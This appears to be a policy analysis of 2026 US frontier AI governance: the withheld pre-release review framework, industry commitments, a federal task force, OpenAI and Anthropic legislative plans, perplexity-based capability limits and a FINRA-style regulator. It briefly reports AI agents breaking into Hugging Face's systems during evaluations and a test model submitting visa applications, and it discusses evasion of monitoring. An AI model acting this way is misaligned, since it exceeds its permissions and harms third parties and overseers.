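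On 9 September, 28 organisations wrote to President Trump asking him to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, led the letter. The signatories included Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute from the right and Public Citizen and Free Press Action from the left. They accepted that the government might have good reason to withhold some portions, but said it must disclose the framework's "standards, requirements, structure, and operational details".

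The organisations argued that early access to a model gives officials a chance to deny or restrict everyone else's access, and that the public cannot oversee that power without knowing the process. They said Congress also needs the framework's text while it considers its own rules for frontier AI. They also argued that showing the framework only to the largest companies could distort the market, "enable regulatory capture" and entrench those companies' models.

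The argument about the market is strongest for small companies that build closed models, because they may have to prepare for a review whose terms their larger competitors already know. It is weaker for open-source developers than the letter suggests, because the framework reportedly exempts their models. They could still miss out on early access to other companies' models if they cannot find out how to become trusted partners, a status that The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* described as one of the most sought-after in corporate America.

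### The lawsuit over the records

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September. It asked for the text, the terms of participation, the participants' names and the criteria for granting access to models. Its *Complaint* (2026) states that it was not seeking the classified benchmarks or thresholds.

The group also said that keeping the framework unpublished hinders safety research. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, independent evaluators began working out how to prevent a repeat. They could not know whether the government's review tests for that kind of escape, so their work might duplicate federal requirements or conflict with them.

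The government first responded in September, with 132 pages of records. Protect Democracy showed them to the AI critic Gary Marcus, who wrote that they revealed the framework only "very partly" (*Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, 2026). Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to four categories. On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cyber policy in the White House, refused to release any records in those categories. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the refusal came despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September.

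Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), an article on a small news site, describes some new information in the letter and its index of withheld records. The government withheld 30 records, totalling 60 pages. One is a seven-page Word document dated 31 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". Another is a draft executive order from 24 May, nine days before Trump signed the final version. The government cited that draft as the record of its legal authority for the framework and for GOLD EAGLE, the clearinghouse for software flaws that it launched in July.

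In the other 28 records, all emails except for one Commerce Department letter, officials told AI laboratories which trusted partners were cleared to use a covered model before release. The earliest dates from 25 June, a day before OpenAI opened its limited preview of GPT-5.6 and more than a month before the framework was finished. According to the index, officials received the laboratories' confidential customer lists and replied with the names they had cleared, and were still doing so on 17 September. This suggests that they did more than give feedback on names, which was how OpenAI had described their role. Officials need a clearer legal basis to choose a company's customers than to look at a model the company shows them voluntarily.

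The government withheld the framework mainly on the ground that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". It relied on an exemption that protects only properly classified information, although an official had implied in August that the framework was unclassified. Officials may have classified it later, or it may include the secret threshold. If it includes the threshold, they could black that out and release the rest, but they told Protect Democracy that they could not reasonably separate any part for release.

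They also cited an exemption for privileged communications, including internal deliberations. Courts have generally not let agencies use the privilege for deliberations to hide a final policy they already apply, though the privilege for presidential communications is separate. A judge can read the document in private to test these claims. Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on them by early November, when the text was still secret. The government had not named the companies taking part or published an agreement with any of them.

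### How far the case for secrecy goes

The best argument for the government's position, given in The Next Web's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret*, is that a published review could show sophisticated attackers what officials check and what they miss. This is a strong reason to keep the benchmark's tasks secret. Developers could also train a model on published tasks, which would make its score a poor measure of its real abilities.

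Whether to publish the threshold is a harder question. Suppose the NSA set it at completing 40 per cent of its hacking tasks. An attacker who had never seen the tasks would learn little from that number, but a developer could hold a model at 39 per cent to avoid review. Officials may already share the threshold with developers, however, in which case secrecy would keep it from everyone except the companies with the most reason to game it. Publishing the threshold might also help foreign governments judge how capable American models are. That is a reason for caution, but it would not justify hiding the general kinds of ability that count.

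Security is a much weaker reason to hide the procedure. The order itself published the 30-day limit and named the officials responsible. An attacker would gain almost nothing from knowing who runs the tests, how long they have and who makes the decision. A few details, such as how the government stores a model's weights, could help a thief, but officials could remove those before publication.

The list of trusted partners also needs some protection, because it would show thieves which organisations hold the most capable models and reveal a laboratory's customers to its competitors. Neither concern applies to the criteria for choosing partners, since a hospital, for example, could learn what it must do to qualify without learning who else has qualified.

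The case for secrecy is weakest for any right of appeal, because a company cannot use a right it does not know about. Whether a company can appeal, by when and to whom are not sensitive details, even though the appeal itself may involve classified evidence, which would require a closed hearing and lawyers with security clearances.

Another defence of the secrecy is that companies speak more freely about their models' weaknesses in private. That could justify protecting what they submit during a review, but the review's rules contain no such information. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, whom Forlini quoted, called the secrecy "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

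### The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

The next agreement between the White House and the companies was public. On 29 September, after a meeting with Trump, the heads of AI companies announced a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although Microsoft had attended the August briefing and has a testing agreement with CAISI.

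The commitment's four points cover internal controls and outside evaluation. They do not create a release gate, because a company can meet all four without showing anyone a model before launch.

The companies promised controls to "monitor the capabilities and alignment" of their models, where alignment means how well a model's behaviour matches what its developer intends. Most of these companies already did some monitoring, so the value of the promise depends on how much they must monitor and what they must do about a bad result. The reported terms set no minimum for either.

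They also promised to give oversight staff enough power to stop models from hacking or entering systems without permission. At the time of the meeting, the New York Times was reporting that OpenAI had ignored employees' security concerns months before the Hugging Face attack, and that executives had pushed for faster testing. Staff with the power to delay a test or a launch might have helped. But each company decides how much power is enough, and an outsider would struggle to find out whether a manager had overruled the oversight staff.

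The promise of independent audits goes further, because it brings in people from outside the company. The terms describe the assessments only broadly, and no public body is responsible for choosing the auditors, so the company presumably chooses them. Listed companies in the United States also hire their own financial auditors, but those auditors work to common standards, and federal overseers inspect their work. Frontier AI audits don't yet have equivalent standards or inspections. Accounting firms are already interested in the work. By early November, a partner at Ernst & Young had published advice for boards on the agreement (Duggan, *What boards need to know about the White House Accord*, 2026).

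An evaluator can still do useful work when the company has chosen it. OpenAI invited two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the Hugging Face attack. In August they published their own reconstruction from about 1,300 transcripts, and Protect Democracy cited it as a model of prompt disclosure. However, OpenAI was free not to invite them, and the attack was already public. An auditor who finds a problem nobody else knows about needs a right to report it, and the reported terms do not provide one.

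Finally, an independent committee of each company's board must review internal reports on these controls. Directors can demand documents and dismiss executives, which no outside auditor can do. But directors owe their duties mainly to the company and its shareholders. A committee may therefore take a risk to the company's reputation more seriously than an equal risk to people who aren't its customers.

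Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", but the White House announced no means of enforcing the agreement. Under the agreement alone, a company that breaks its word therefore faces only criticism from the public, its employees and the other signatories. Criticism can work when a failure is visible, but most failures to monitor a model or heed a warning happen inside the company.

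A voluntary promise can also gain legal force indirectly. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company that deceives consumers about its practices, and investors may sue over misleading statements. Either case would need a promise specific enough to show that the company broke it. A promise to publish an audit by March could support a case, but a promise of "robust internal controls" probably could not. When Trump listed the agencies that would deal with bad actors, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA, but not the FTC.

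Meta's Mark Zuckerberg called the agreement "a start", and Anthropic's Dario Amodei said ways to address AI's "very real risks" were still under discussion. But the agreement takes the place of legislation for now, since Trump opposes a federal law and Congress is at an impasse. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks.

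### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced a task force on AI five days after the companies signed. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it. He previously chaired the SEC (Combs, 2026, *Donald Trump says Jay Clayton will lead AI 'super intelligence' task force*). The other leaders are FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon technology chief Emil Michael and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal government's personnel office. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members, according to Carter (2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

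The task force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Trump said it would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). That list is much broader than in the order, which told agencies to design the framework with developers. But being consulted gives these groups no right to see a draft, and they can say little about the review without reading its rules.

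The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on 15 October, and gave itself 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, described how the task force divided the work. Clayton and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross will run a working group on the September commitments. Michael will build a system for laboratories to warn the government early about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. The President's science advisers will write a report on cybersecurity, biological risks, and "model control and accountability".

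Cairncross's part in the working group matters because two weeks later his office signed the refusal to release the framework. The working group could fill the largest gaps in the September commitments by setting a standard for audits and deciding who may carry them out. If it did this privately with the six signatories, outsiders would again have no way to judge whose interests the standard served.

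The task force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late reports, weak fixes or attempts to avoid responsibility, according to Stan. Their first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The government needs early warnings of such incidents, but a company that expects a response like the one Anthropic met in June has a reason to investigate longer before reporting. Clear rules on what to report, by when, and what happens afterwards would reduce that incentive to delay and let officials show that a company had reported late.

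The White House said the first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules. Gold reported in *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (2026) that the task force is concentrating on using current law to make companies behave responsibly. The export control on Anthropic's models showed that current law gives the task force real power. But neither that power nor the "morally binding" agreement requires a developer to submit its next model for review before release.

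## The permanent rules that OpenAI and Anthropic propose

Congress would probably have to pass a law to make a review compulsory, and two of the companies that helped with the White House framework have published plans for one. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* is dated 2 June 2026, the day Trump signed the executive order. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) came out eight days later, together with *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Both companies want Congress to require testing of the most capable models. They differ on whether the government may stop a release, and on preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same matter. Unlike the White House framework, these plans are public, so anyone can check which provisions would burden the company that wrote them and which would help it against its rivals.

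### OpenAI's blueprint

OpenAI starts from three state laws on frontier AI: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. It wants Congress to turn their common elements into national law, an approach it calls "reverse federalism". Developers would have to test for severe risks, publish a safety framework (a written plan for handling dangerous capabilities), hire an outside auditor every year, report serious incidents and protect employees who raise concerns. The risks include cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, models that escape human control, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of more capable AI.

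CAISI would also evaluate "the most capable frontier models" before their public release. OpenAI does not define that group by computing power, spending or test results, although it wants the rules to spare startups. In its provision-by-provision commentary on the blueprint, the Institute for Security and Technology replied that a startup that reached the top tier would still face the cost of audits and evaluations. OpenAI leaves open where that tier begins and who pays, and the answers would determine whether the plan protects new companies or entrenches old ones.

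Private firms certified by CAISI would periodically examine the largest developers, including the models that a company uses only internally, which most release gates don't cover. The agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems were running in OpenAI's internal evaluations, so a review tied to a public launch might have come too late. But the institute doubts that Congress needs to create a new industry of private assessors for only about five frontier laboratories. Government staff could do the work, perhaps sooner, and the companies they examined would not be paying them.

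CAISI could not block a release or delay it past a deadline, but the developer would have to publish CAISI's findings and explain how it had responded. This would discourage companies from ignoring warnings, because customers and anyone who later sued could use the published findings as evidence. Publication would do much less to prevent the worst harms, since neither embarrassment nor a lawsuit can undo a catastrophe. The institute suggests that a missed deadline should lead to a limited extension instead of automatic permission, which would also address OpenAI's concern about endless delay.

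On liability, OpenAI would hold developers to account for "severe harms" and opposes "blanket safe harbors", which protect a company from lawsuits if it has complied with regulations. It could still support narrower protection. The blueprint doesn't specify how careful a developer must be, who may sue, or whether following the federal rules would count as evidence of care. Until Congress settles those points, a developer could not estimate what the provision would cost it.

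OpenAI's preemption clause would displace state laws on "the same frontier safety risks" once the federal framework was in place. States could still legislate on matters such as youth protection and electricity. The institute found that OpenAI had specified preemption in far more detail than the measurement methods, thresholds and assessors that the rest of the plan needs. That finding overstates the difference, because the plan gives preemption only a few lines and the institute itself expects years of litigation over which risks count as "the same".

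The parts differ much more in how soon they could take effect. Congress could end the state laws on a single date, while CAISI might need years to work out how to measure recursive self-improvement or loss of control. Even settling the definitions could take that long. A 2022 law requires operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents, and the institute notes that four years later there was still no settled definition of which incidents count.

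Under the blueprint, compulsory evaluations would begin only after CAISI had built up its expertise and capacity. Congress could therefore meet the condition that the federal framework be "in place" by passing the whole law, stop California from enforcing its own law, and then wait years for the first federal evaluation. Congress could close this gap by delaying preemption until CAISI had been running evaluations for, say, a year. OpenAI could accept that delay and still get the single national system it wants.

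Preemption would help every large developer that now has to follow several state laws, so it would give OpenAI no advantage over Anthropic or Google. The provision most likely to favour OpenAI over smaller rivals would bar federal agencies from using frontier models that had not gone through a recognised safety evaluation. OpenAI already has a testing agreement with CAISI, while a newcomer would have to queue for an evaluation before it could sell to the government. The institute considers the idea reasonable but warns that officials could end up buying only from a few established companies. OpenAI also asks for tighter export controls on chips, which would hold back its Chinese competitors.

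### Anthropic's framework

Anthropic is much more exact about which developers its rules would cover. They would apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The computing threshold is a tenth of the one Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed, but the financial test would exempt many developers above that threshold. If Northlight earned $80 million and spent $300 million on research, it could release Tern without a review even if Tern were as dangerous as Anthropic's own models. Anthropic accepts that dangerous models may become cheaper to train and that a threshold based on capabilities may then make sense.

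Covered developers would test for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. They would publish a risk report at least every six months and tell the government about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Each would have to hire an independent evaluator within six months of the law's enactment. The evaluator would see the unredacted reports, use the developer's most capable models and question its staff, then say in a published review whether it agreed with the developer's estimate of each risk.

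Anthropic acknowledges that developers might shop around for a lenient evaluator. It suggests that an agency could rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random, particularly when the stakes are high. It also suggests paying evaluators from a common fund, and eventually having a government agency do the evaluations. But these are options for later, and a legislature could adopt the basic requirement while letting developers keep choosing their own evaluators.

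Amodei wants AI regulation to follow the model of the Federal Aviation Administration, which in practice relies heavily on manufacturers' own employees to check aircraft. He writes that the release of an unsafe model "should be blocked or reversed". The framework is more tentative. It lists ways to block or deter dangerous releases and allows that legislators could begin with a lighter version. In its main option, a government agency could act if:

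- a developer had not completed or published the required reports and evaluation;
- the evaluator was not qualified or not independent enough;
- the evaluator had too little time or access;
- the developer's own assessment or the independent evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with safeguards.

The agency could then seek fines, a ban on releasing further covered models or, in extreme cases, restrictions on a model already in use. One suggested safeguard against overreach would require the agency to go to court for any of these. Another would stop it from acting on its own assessment of the risk. Suppose Northlight's evaluator concluded that Tern was safe, while the agency's scientists believed it could help someone make a nerve agent. The agency could question whether the evaluator was qualified and had enough time and access, but if so, it could do nothing about Tern.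 With that safeguard, the evaluator would hold much of the power that Amodei wants to give the government, so it is crucial who picks the evaluator.

Anthropic also wants the agency to treat equally capable models alike, and developers to be able to get rapid court review. Its dispute with the Pentagon had already given it reasons to want such protections. The export control directive, which came two days after the framework, covered Fable 5 but not the other companies' models that had matched it in Anthropic's tests. Under a rule of equal treatment, Anthropic could have challenged this difference in court. These protections would help any company that had lost favour with the government, including Anthropic's competitors.

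Anthropic asks for less protection from liability and state law than OpenAI does. Under its proposal, a developer that complied with federal rules would get no immunity under state law, no safe harbour and no presumption that it had behaved properly. Anthropic says Congress should displace state laws only if the federal system at least matches the strongest measures in Anthropic's framework. Even then, it says, preemption should cover only specific functions, such as testing models for catastrophic risk or licensing evaluators, and courts should resolve unclear cases in favour of the states. Anthropic could therefore still face lawsuits and state rules that a broader federal law might end.

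When the plan came out, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of using strict rules to lock in its own dominance. The financial thresholds count against that charge, because they exempt the small companies that an incumbent would want to burden. But Anthropic would have less to change than most of the covered companies, because its own safety policy already provides for risk reports much like those it wants the law to require. The power to restrict a model after release also suits a company that keeps its models on its own servers. A developer of open models could not comply with such an order, so it would have to be surer of a model's safety before releasing it. That may be the right result, but it would be harder on Meta or Nvidia than on Anthropic.

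Amodei also announced that Anthropic would put "substantial financial backing" behind its legislative proposals. Opponents can answer published arguments, but few groups outside the industry can match a frontier developer's spending. In the same essay, he worries that companies may become powerful enough to capture the state, and argues that neither governments nor companies can safely have full control of AI.

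### The Great American AI Act draft

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act in the same week as OpenAI's blueprint. The draft ran to 269 pages, and the first arguments about it were mostly about preemption, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*. Both companies' plans also address preemption, although Anthropic would allow it only on strict conditions.

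Incident reporting is the clearest point of agreement, since the draft and both companies' proposals include it. All of them would also need a more capable government tester. OpenAI asks for "sufficient funding" for CAISI without naming a sum, while the draft implies about $100 million a year, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. That is ten times CAISI's present budget. The institute expects the main difficulties at that level of funding to be competing with the industry for experts and setting up classified computing facilities.

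The bill's sponsors could not have drawn on OpenAI's published blueprint, because a 269-page bill takes a long time to write and they had already finished when the blueprint appeared. The timing does not show that OpenAI shaped the bill, even though its chief executive, Sam Altman, met congressional leaders that week. OpenAI might have sent suggestions earlier in private, or it might have seen the draft and written its blueprint to fit. The sponsors and OpenAI could also both have copied state laws, since California already required developers to report critical incidents. Only earlier drafts, correspondence or records of meetings could show which of these happened.

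### Perplexity as a limit on capability

Neither company's June plan contains an agreed way to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement. OpenAI proposes that CAISI develop one with developers, using figures the developers supply. The Institute for Security and Technology considers this the most lasting source of influence in the blueprint, because whoever defines the measure also defines what counts as dangerous. Even if Congress wrote a neutral law, companies could still decide much of its effect by helping to define the measure.

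On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* for using perplexity to compare developers' models and inform shared safety standards. On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called in *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that laboratories would agree on the limits and put safeguards in place before each increase in capability.

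Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, across an enormous collection of text. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, it practises tasks such as solving science problems and writing code, and the training rewards good results. Pachocki's measure applies to the model after pretraining. Testers give it a text it has not seen and note the probability p that it assigned to each token that actually came next. For a text of n tokens,

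perplexity = exp[(−ln p₁ − ln p₂ − … − ln pₙ) / n].

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8 to the three tokens of a short phrase. The values of −ln p are about 0.693, 1.386 and 0.223. Their average, 0.768, is the log-perplexity, also called the pretraining loss, and the perplexity is exp(0.768), or about 2.15. Perfect prediction gives a perplexity of 1, and a model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit on capability would be a minimum perplexity that developers agreed not to go below.

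Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when log-perplexity on OpenAI's test reaches roughly 0.68 to 0.7, a perplexity of about 2. He also wants developers to stop at "common limits" until they reach a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One possible milestone is a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning. David Manheim (2026) quoted the proposal in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*.

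Developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of computing. A limit on perplexity would account for those gains, while a limit on computing power, such as Anthropic's 10²⁵ operations, does not. A commenter quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) made this point but doubted that perplexity was exactly the right measure.

OpenAI also published figures for 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, all tested on the same unseen text from its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR by Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026. After February it fell at a rate of 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. Perplexity itself had been falling by about 2 per cent a year, and the newer rate is about 14 per cent. That rate rests on less than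 a year of releases, so it may not last. If it does, the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models would fall from 0.70 to 0.68 in under seven weeks, compared with about eleven months at the old rate. Developers would have very little time to agree on safeguards once their models approached a limit.

### Anthropic's reply and the choice of measure

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed OpenAI's figures, published Anthropic's loss curve and offered to work on shared measures. He called loss an excellent research tool but found three drawbacks to using it as a limit.

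The measure takes no account of reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared several of OpenAI's models using Anthropic's internal score for general capability, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 and o1 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, yet it scored only 137 against o3's 149. A limit set between those two losses would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let the more capable o3 through. Anthropic produced the scores, but the gap between GPT-4.5 and o3 is large enough that a somewhat different test would probably not reverse their order.

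Kaplan argued that developers could also evade the limit with almost no downside, by changing training in ways that worsen the loss figure without weakening the model. Overconfidence, for example, can worsen the figure without making a model's choices less accurate. Suppose two models each choose between two possible tokens four times, and both choose correctly three times. If the first always gives its choice a probability of 0.6, its perplexity is about 1.84. If the second always gives its choice 0.99, its one mistake raises its perplexity to about 3.19, although it made the same choices. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves mathematically that perplexity does not always favour the more accurate model. A company could exploit that difference to stay on the permitted side of a limit, so a regulator would have to look at more than the final number.

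Kaplan's third objection was that a limit on pretraining would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning and, according to 凤凰网, has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would keep loss as one measure and add three more: a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

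Which developers a limit restricts most therefore depends on what it measures. A limit on loss alone would restrict a developer that improved its models mainly through pretraining more than one that relied on reinforcement learning. OpenAI's pretraining has advanced quickly since February, so its proposal could well restrict OpenAI itself. Kaplan's additional measures would also count gains from Anthropic's training environments. Each added measure would make the system stricter if a developer had to stop at the first limit it reached, but looser if it only had to stop after reaching all of them.

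A model's perplexity also depends on how it divides text into tokens. Lambert explains in *Perplexity of a probability distribution* that perplexities can't be compared between models with different token vocabularies. Manheim points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. In the earlier example, the model gave the phrase a probability of 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 0.1. A second model that gave it the same probability but divided it into four tokens instead of three would have a perplexity of about 1.78 instead of 2.15. Only the second model would fall below a limit of 2, although both predicted the phrase equally well. Without a correction, the limit would therefore restrict Anthropic before OpenAI even if their models were equally capable. Nothing suggests that Pachocki intended this, and testers could largely correct for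 it by averaging over characters instead of tokens.

The choice of test text needs more thought. OpenAI measured its models on its own private code, which may resemble other OpenAI code in their training data, and competitors cannot run the same test without access to that code. A shared limit needs a text that none of the developers has trained on. CAISI could keep such a text secret and run the measurement itself, which would prevent developers from choosing material that makes their models look less capable.

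In June, OpenAI wrote that decisions about the pace of AI should go through democratic processes and should not be left to "any one lab, company, or special interest group". Pachocki, by contrast, proposes that developers set the limit themselves by agreeing on an industry standard. OpenAI also asked in its June blueprint for legal certainty so that developers could collaborate on safety. The Institute for Security and Technology read this as a request for protection from antitrust law, and warned that companies could use the same protection to coordinate their capability thresholds and release norms, which would weaken competition. An agreement to stop at a given perplexity would be coordination of that kind, even if it made everyone safer, and the companies would need the government's permission or a law to be confident that it was legal.

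## The plan for an industry-funded regulator modelled on FINRA

Competing brokerage firms in the United States can write common rules without breaking antitrust law because Congress authorised the arrangement by statute. They do it through the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a self-regulatory organisation that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises. In the summer of 2026, Google, the head of its AI laboratory and the US Treasury Secretary all backed a similar body for frontier AI. It would examine AI companies' models, and the companies would fund it and probably sit on its board.

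### How FINRA works

A brokerage firm has to belong to FINRA before it can trade securities. Congress did not generally require brokers to join such a body until 1983, as Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy pointed out in the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026). FINRA has more than 3,200 member firms, and industry fees fund its $1.3 billion budget, which is almost as large as the SEC's.

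FINRA's board has 22 to 25 governors. The chief executive has one seat, the industry has ten and members of the public have the rest, according to FINRA's *Election Notice* (2026). Member firms elect seven of the industry governors, and some of those seats are reserved for small and mid-size firms, so the largest brokers cannot take them all. The board appoints the other three industry governors and all the public governors from a nominating committee's list, so industry governors have a vote on who represents the public.

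FINRA's staff inspect firms and investigate suspected violations. Its penalties include fines, repayment of customers, suspension and a permanent bar from the business. A firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and then to a federal court. Some critics think FINRA has a conflict of interest because it spends the fines it collects. FINRA accounts for fines separately from its operating budget and restricts their use (FINRA, 2026), but its board still decides how to spend the money.

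FINRA writes its own rules and must file them with the SEC, but minor changes take effect on filing. In March 2026 FINRA's board approved five proposals, including one to shorten the waiting periods for exams, according to FindKnowDo's *FINRA Board of Governors Approves Five Rule Proposals Under Rule Modernization Initiative* (2026). On 29 June FINRA filed an amendment to Rule 1210, on registration requirements, which is probably the same measure. If so, it went from the board's vote to legal force in about three months. The SEC asked for public comments two weeks after the amendment took effect, in its *Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness of a Proposed Rule Change* (2026). For changes of this kind, the public has 60 days to comment and the SEC can reverse the rule.

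Larger changes need the SEC's approval first. In June 2025 FINRA's board voted to ease the limits on performance projections, or forecasts of what an investment will earn (GRIP, *FINRA updates rules and rethinks oversight with broader input*, 2025). A year later, FINRA (2026) answered comments and amended the proposal, and the SEC took comments on the new version until 28 July. By then, nearly fourteen months after the vote, the SEC still had to decide. Thomas estimates that the comment cycle for a full revision takes a few months, so this rule may have been unusually slow.

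### The 1996 order and the fight over the board

The public governors have a majority because of a scandal. In the early 1990s, dealers on the Nasdaq stock market avoided quoting many large stocks in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the gap between their buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, at investors' expense. FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, both owned the market and was responsible for policing it. In August 1996 the SEC found that the association had failed to investigate and enforce some of its rules properly, and that dealers had exercised undue influence over its regulatory work. The SEC ordered the association to carry out 14 undertakings, one of which required substantial public representation in its governance.

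FINRA wants to give the industry a majority on its board again. On 2 November 2026 it asked the SEC to approve a smaller board on which industry governors would outnumber public ones by one or two, according to Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026). On the smallest permitted board, seven industry governors would sit with five public ones and the chief executive. The industry could also have majorities on the nominations and regulatory policy committees, though the audit committee would keep its public majority. FINRA says the change would bring in more expertise. It argues that the old conflict ended when its predecessor sold Nasdaq in 2006, and that professional staff, independent hearings and the SEC protect its independence.

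The sale of Nasdaq removed one conflict, since FINRA no longer polices a market it owns. But the firms on its board would still choose rules for themselves and their competitors. The request matters for AI because supporters of a similar body for AI offer an independent majority as a main defence against capture. FINRA's majority rests on its by-laws and an SEC order, and the SEC can change both without a vote in Congress. A law creating an AI body could itself require an independent majority.

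### The versions for AI

In April, Thomas proposed a self-regulatory organisation for AI. He suggested that the government recognise the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members then included every major American laboratory except xAI, and give it legal powers and a supervisor.

Google took up the idea in June in *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America*, which suggested a "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO. The paper named several precedents, including FINRA, the American Medical Association and the body that sets reliability standards for the electricity grid. These have very different powers. Brokers must join FINRA to trade, but doctors can practise without joining the American Medical Association, so the comparison leaves open how much power a FARO would have over Google.

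Google's plan would create the new regulator for severe frontier risks and leave more familiar harms largely to existing law. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* objected that a company that draws this line helps define what counts as an AI problem. Thomas would also limit the body to catastrophic risks. The limit is practical because the people who can test whether a model can help someone make nerve agents know little about its effect on wages. It becomes a problem if politicians treat the new body as a complete answer to AI's harms.

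Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, set out his version in an essay published on 14 July, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. It called for a US-led standards body. Companies would submit frontier models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Participation would be voluntary at first, then required for deployment in the United States once the process had been shown to work. According to Fortune (2026), the leading laboratories would fund the body, and its board would include independent technical experts and people from the open-source community. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reported that the body could also coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the dangers grew.

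Three days later, Bloomberg reported, in an article republished by Claims Journal, that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent AI regulator under the SEC. Officials wanted to satisfy both banks worried about cyberattacks and AI companies that had complained about the treatment of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. The plan would give both industries a larger role in setting safety standards. Bloomberg's sources could not say which tests the regulator would run, who would fund it or what exactly the SEC would do.

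Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, who rarely agree, all praised Hassabis's plan. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) concluded that Altman, Hassabis and Anthropic's Dario Amodei basically agreed on a system in which a body could limit access to models it considered too dangerous. That overstates the agreement, because OpenAI's June blueprint would not have let the government's tester block a release.

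At the end of July, *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) filled in many of the missing details. It set the membership threshold at 10²⁶ operations and would let only the government change it. Independent governors would outnumber industry ones by two or three. Thomas had suggested in April that every member firm should have a seat, but now preferred elected seats, so that no single company could easily push through a rule that hurt its rivals. Models would have to pass safety tests before deployment, including deployment only to the developer's own staff. The body could order extra tests or closer monitoring, while the supervising agency would handle large fines and the suspension of models already in use.

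He also rejected the Treasury's choice of the SEC as supervisor, because the SEC knows how to oversee a self-regulatory organisation but cannot evaluate cyber or biological threats. He would build the supervisor around CAISI instead. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission oversees the grid's standards body under its own statute, although Fortune described the SEC as the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to oversee such organisations. The SEC's powers concern securities, so Congress would have to act before either the SEC or CAISI could compel a developer to submit a model.

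### Where the Treasury plan stands

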